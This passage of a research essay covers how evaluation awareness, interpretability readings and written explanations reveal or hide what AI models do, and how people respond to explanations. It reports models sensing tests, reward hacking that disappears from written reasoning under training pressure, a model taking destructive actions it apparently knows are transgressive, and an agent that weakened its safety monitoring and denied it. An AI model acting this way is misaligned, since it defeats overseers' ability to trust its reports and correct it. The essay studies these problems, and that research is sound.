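Next, they steered the model using a direction that represented the difference between being told it was being tested and being told something comparable. Adding this direction increased measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced the awareness. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

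Comparing tests with real use and rewriting prompts both change the text that the model reads. An explainer that only recovered the prompt and recognized its resemblance to a test would produce the same pattern. The judge also counted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, although a model can recognize a problem's format without believing it is being tested. Steering is better evidence of whether the NLA does more than recover the prompt, because the prompt stays the same. If the NLA mentions a test after researchers add a "test" direction, this shows only that it can detect the direction. The drop in such mentions after researchers subtract the direction is more informative, since it suggests that the ordinary descriptions had been responding to something already in the activations.

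All this supports using the measure for comparisons, as long as the method and its rate of false alarms are the same on both sides. It doesn't support reading 26% as the probability that the model assigned to being tested, or even as the share of problems on which it suspected a test. The number depends on an arbitrary choice of how many tokens to sample. If each description has an independent probability $q$ of a false alarm, the probability of flagging a response after $n$ descriptions is

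$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q$ at 0.1%, that is about 5% for 50 descriptions and 18% for 200, although nothing about the model has changed.

The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected suspicion less often than Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test. The 50 tokens often missed the short passage where the model said so, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion.

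Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue against the simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, because the model might piece together clues it had not considered at the time, or lie. They think an NLA is less likely to do either, because it receives only one activation and its training rewards it for describing that activation fully. They call the claim about piecing together clues speculative, and elsewhere they list an NLA's ability to infer things from an activation as a limitation.

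### What later documentation relies on

A system card is a company's report on a new model's abilities and risks. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage from that model's card in which Anthropic reports that the model mentioned less often than its predecessor that it was being tested. Anthropic also warns that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Without this evidence from outside the model's own text, readers might have concluded that its behaviour in tests had become a better guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

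Anthropic has since made wider use of internal readings. The June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 acknowledges that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and adds that "our interpretability analyses indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". This is a claim about what the model represents, and it leaves open whether that awareness affects what the model does. The researchers also steered Mythos 5 against its awareness that something is grading its work. This changed how the model communicated in coding tasks, which is better evidence that its awareness of being graded plays some part in its behaviour.

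The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists its analyses of the model's internals under "Reliability of this assessment", where they help readers decide how far to trust the behavioural tests. Both cards also describe models that question their own accounts of themselves. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to verify its self-reports against evidence of its internal states, and Opus 5 often remarked that it can't introspect reliably. Although these remarks are good advice, they are self-reports too, so they add little to the evidence from experiments.

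By November, Anthropic was using internal readings to make causal claims. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with the 26% for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which counted any mention of a test, even if it wasn't connected to a choice.

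cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even whether it makes the behaviour better or worse. That is a serious gap. If suspicion made the model more careful, the audit would overstate how safe it is in real use, and if suspicion made no difference, the 43% would hardly matter. A judge who finds a connection in the readings has found a plausible hypothesis about one transcript. Testing it would mean suppressing the suspicion and seeing whether the model made a different choice.

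### Training that reached the reasoning

A company's own training can also change what a model writes about its work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example involving reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google analysed a small existing training run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning.

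According to the report passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features associated with hacking are a fair guide to the total number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled ($1.26\times 36.4/11.2\approx 4.1$).

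A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. Google could tell because it also examined the solutions directly, without relying on the model's account of them. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Training pressure on the reasoning therefore likely caused the drop in mentions, though the evidence comes from only two runs.

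Even at the end, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks, so it remained worth reading. It is uncertain how long that will last. OpenAI warns that models' reasoning about feedback and oversight may not stay legible in the chain of thought as training continues. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro proved unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for that ability did not yet exist.

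A model's account of its actions can also be false. OpenAI acknowledged this in October 2026 when it described an agent that had weakened its safety monitoring and then denied doing so. Claims about actions are easier to check than claims about reasons if someone keeps a record the agent can't alter.

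## How people respond to explanations they can and cannot check

A reliable record helps only the people who consult it, and most users see only an AI model's answer and an explanation. They have to decide from those whether to believe the answer. In many experiments, people who read explanations accepted more of the right answers but also more of the wrong ones. If the explanations had helped them decide, they would have accepted fewer wrong answers.

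### More agreement with right and wrong answers

In early studies, people made better decisions with an AI's explained advice than they did alone, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI would have done better still without them. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Anyone who copied the AI's answers would have done better than the average person working with it, so the improvement doesn't show that explanations helped people spot the AI's mistakes.

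Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. People judging beer reviews were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. When the words behind the recommendation were also highlighted, they were right 88% of the time. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, which offset any gain when it was right. On book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were easy for people to see.

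Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, which tested explanations written by ChatGPT. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. When Theta was right, an explanation raised agreement with its answer from 67% to 78%. When Theta was wrong, an explanation raised agreement from 78% to 83%. Agreement with the wrong answers was high even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Whether Theta was right or wrong, people who saw an explanation were also more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

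Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

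*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI says only that the maze has a way out, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path. A valid path confirms the AI's answer, but a path that crosses a wall shows only that the explanation is wrong, because the maze may still have another way out.

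The explanation also has to suit the question. If a maze has three exits and the AI says which one is nearest, drawing the path to that exit barely helps, because another exit might be nearer. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm, but a highlighted enthusiastic sentence at the start of a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

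Fok and Weld compared their theory with 29 published results. In 21 of them, people who received AI advice with explanations did not outperform the better of the AI alone and people alone. In three more, including two from Bansal and colleagues, they did outperform both, but recommendations and confidence scores without explanations had the same effect. The other five results were clear successes, and involved mazes, quiz trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions on which people could interact with the AI. According to Fok and Weld, people could use the explanations to verify the AI's advice in these five cases and in none of the others.

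This match is perfect, but the results had already been published when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. The evidence would be stronger if someone had classified the explanations before running the experiments.

### Visual puzzles and verbal arguments

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of support on two very different tasks. The first used RAVEN puzzles, grids of shapes with one panel missing. In a first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation in words or as a heat map, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose after the explanation.

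In a second experiment, 100 people attempted ten puzzles each, in five groups of 20. One group worked without help. Another saw only the AI's answer, and the other three saw the answer with a language model's explanation, a heat map, or the probability the AI gave each option. The AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles. Cohen and colleagues then gave LSAT questions to another 80 people. This time, explanations by LSAT experts replaced the heat maps, and no group worked without help. The table shows how often people accepted the AI's right answers. It also shows what Cohen and colleagues call error recovery, which is how often people chose the right answer when the AI was wrong.

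| Task | Support | Accepted right answers | Error recovery | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| RAVEN | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| LSAT | AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

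Each group of 20 people saw 80 wrong answers, so on the RAVEN puzzles the group with explanations recovered 13 times and the group with probabilities 30 times. The first version of the paper called the advantage of probabilities significant, but its reported test for recovery compares all the conditions at once, not just these two. The 80 cases in each group also came from only 20 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The first version's subtitle was "When LLM Explanations Fail to Improve Human-AI Team Performance", while a revised version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, has the subtitle "Different Strategies for Different Tasks". This softer subtitle fits the results better, since the language model's explanations led to the lowest recovery rate on one task and the highest on the other.

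Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words are hard to apply to shapes but suit LSAT questions, which are verbal arguments. They also say the probabilities were less informative on the LSAT because the model was often very confident when it was wrong. Fok and Weld's theory didn't clearly predict the result, because Fok and Weld had classified the LSAT explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiment as not allowing verification. The theory might still explain it, since a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the argument in the question. Even in the most successful group, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

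### Showing people the evidence

One alternative to explaining an answer is to show people its source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check details, such as where a study took place, that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Of these details, 30% were deliberately wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and another saw a language model's explanation. People accepted 71.5% of the details with the full article, 64.7% with the paragraphs and 86.5% with the explanations.

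Overall accuracy differed much less. It was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanations. These averages hide a large difference in how many errors people caught. If people accept a share $r$ of the right answers and reject a share $d$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{acceptance}=0.7r+0.3(1-d),\qquad \text{accuracy}=0.7r+0.3d.$$

Solving for $d$ shows that people caught roughly 74% of the errors with the article, 81% with the paragraphs and only 41% with the explanations. The group with explanations kept its overall accuracy up by accepting nearly all the right answers.

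People did answer faster with explanations, taking about 25 seconds per answer, compared with 33 with the paragraphs and 46 with the article. Irons and colleagues had told the language model to justify each answer, although it sometimes wrote that a wrong answer was wrong. Explanations that gave arguments for and against an answer might do less harm.

Links to sources had a similar benefit in Kim and colleagues' experiment. When Theta gave links but no explanation, agreement with its wrong answers fell from 78% to 68%, while agreement with its right answers rose from 67% to 73%. Adding an explanation to the links brought agreement with wrong answers back up to 77%. Most participants, 189 of the 308, never clicked a link, and some said links made an answer seem more credible. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't.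 Part of that difference may be because more careful people are more likely to click.

Researchers can also make explanations easier to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 undergraduates reviewed worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Some saw ordinary text, and others saw one of three interactive versions, which kept a summary of the problem in view and gave each quantity its own colour. One version also drew the steps as a graph. The students judged 73.5% of solutions correctly with ordinary text and 80.6% to 85.6% with the interactive versions.

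Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student could have scored 90% by rejecting them all. The rate at which students found the faulty step is therefore a better measure. That rate was 66.1% with ordinary text and 85.2% with the graph, which is good evidence that presentation can help people check a solution.

### Popular formats and better models

People don't necessarily prefer the explanation formats that help them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 present solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats. They kept only problems GPT-5 solved correctly in every format, then planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited from university classes looked for errors and chose a favourite format.

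| Format | Favourite | False alarms | Located the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Chain of thought chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for locating errors. But participants' preferences sometimes matched their performance. They most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, and they did locate over 90% of the errors in it, though they also reported more nonexistent errors in it than in any other format.

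These rates are imprecise because each participant looked for errors in only one solution per format. The difference between 7.7% and 20.8% is only a handful of false alarms. In the factual problems, Lim and colleagues planted errors in only two of the formats, which makes the last column harder to compare. Each format also came from a different prompt, so the solutions differed in wording and length as well as structure. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting the same reasoning in different ways.

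*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that better models write explanations that make their remaining mistakes easier to see. In the first experiment, 19 undergraduates judged a model's answers to competition mathematics problems. Seeing the model's justifications made practically no difference to their accuracy. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification, a difference of four judgements out of 152.

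To compare many models, Zhu and colleagues used language models as judges, after finding that their verdicts agreed moderately well with the students'. Simply counting correct verdicts would reward judges for trusting an accurate model. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts everything is also right 90% of the time. They therefore divided the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right or wrong and whether a judge had assessed it correctly without the justification. The score is the average of the judges' accuracy in the four groups once they had seen the justification:

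$$v_{\text{bal}}=\tfrac14\left(v_{\text{right, correct}}+v_{\text{right, mistaken}}+v_{\text{wrong, correct}}+v_{\text{wrong, mistaken}}\right),$$

where the first word describes the answer and the second describes the verdict without the justification. A judge who accepts everything scores 0.5.

The most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores, mainly because their justifications for wrong answers were more convincing. For one small model, training on preferences between responses reduced the judges' accuracy from 0.717 to 0.602 on wrong answers that they had previously accepted. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made wrong answers more fluent, though a better model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to catch for other reasons.

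Rewriting the justifications in a different style, or adding words that expressed the model's confidence, did not help. On mathematics problems, scores improved when a model compared its solution with other attempts and rewrote the justification to show where they differed. On factual questions, scores improved when the justification included the results of an outside fact-check. Both methods gave the judges evidence that the original justification lacked. But the judges were language models, so the methods still need testing on people.

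### A correct answer and a faithful explanation

These experiments measured whether people could tell that an answer or a written solution was correct, not whether they could tell that an explanation was faithful to the model's computation. Kim and colleagues define an explanation as reasons why an answer is correct, not why the model gave it. Lim and colleagues likewise don't treat the reasoning they showed people as a faithful record.

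Fok and Weld argue that when someone is making a single decision, an unfaithful explanation that lets them verify the answer is more useful than a faithful one that doesn't. Claude's schoolbook account of 36 + 59, for example, lets a reader confirm the answer even though it apparently misdescribes how Claude got it. Fok and Weld suggest that explanations of how a model works may be more useful for debugging and auditing.

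An older experiment comes closer to testing whether unfaithful explanations lead people to trust a model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender to label defendants as risky or not. They also produced a simpler set of rules that imitated the classifier's outputs using features users would expect, such as prior jail time and missed court dates, without mentioning race or gender. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when shown the simpler rules as when shown its real ones.

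Such explanations are usually scored on fidelity, which measures how closely their outputs match the model's. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. Suppose that everyone of one race in a set of cases lives in the same district, and nobody else lives there. A rule that labels people from that district as risky then gives the same outputs as one that labels people of that race as risky, but only the second mentions race. Rudin made the reverse point about COMPAS, that an imitation can use race when the original doesn't. Reading the imitation therefore can't show whether the original uses race. To find out, someone has to inspect the original or change a person's race in its input and see whether the output changes.

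None of these experiments tested model developers. Most participants were students or paid online workers, and the legal experts in the bail study were potential users of the classifier. But Bansal and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them, so technical training may not be enough to prevent this.

The experiments also didn't involve descriptions of a model's activations. AI agents read the descriptions in Anthropic's audit of the misaligned Haiku, and Denamganaï's judges were language models too. I expect people would have trouble with the false details in such descriptions because, unlike Irons and colleagues' participants, they would have no article to check a claim against when it concerns what the model suspects or intends.
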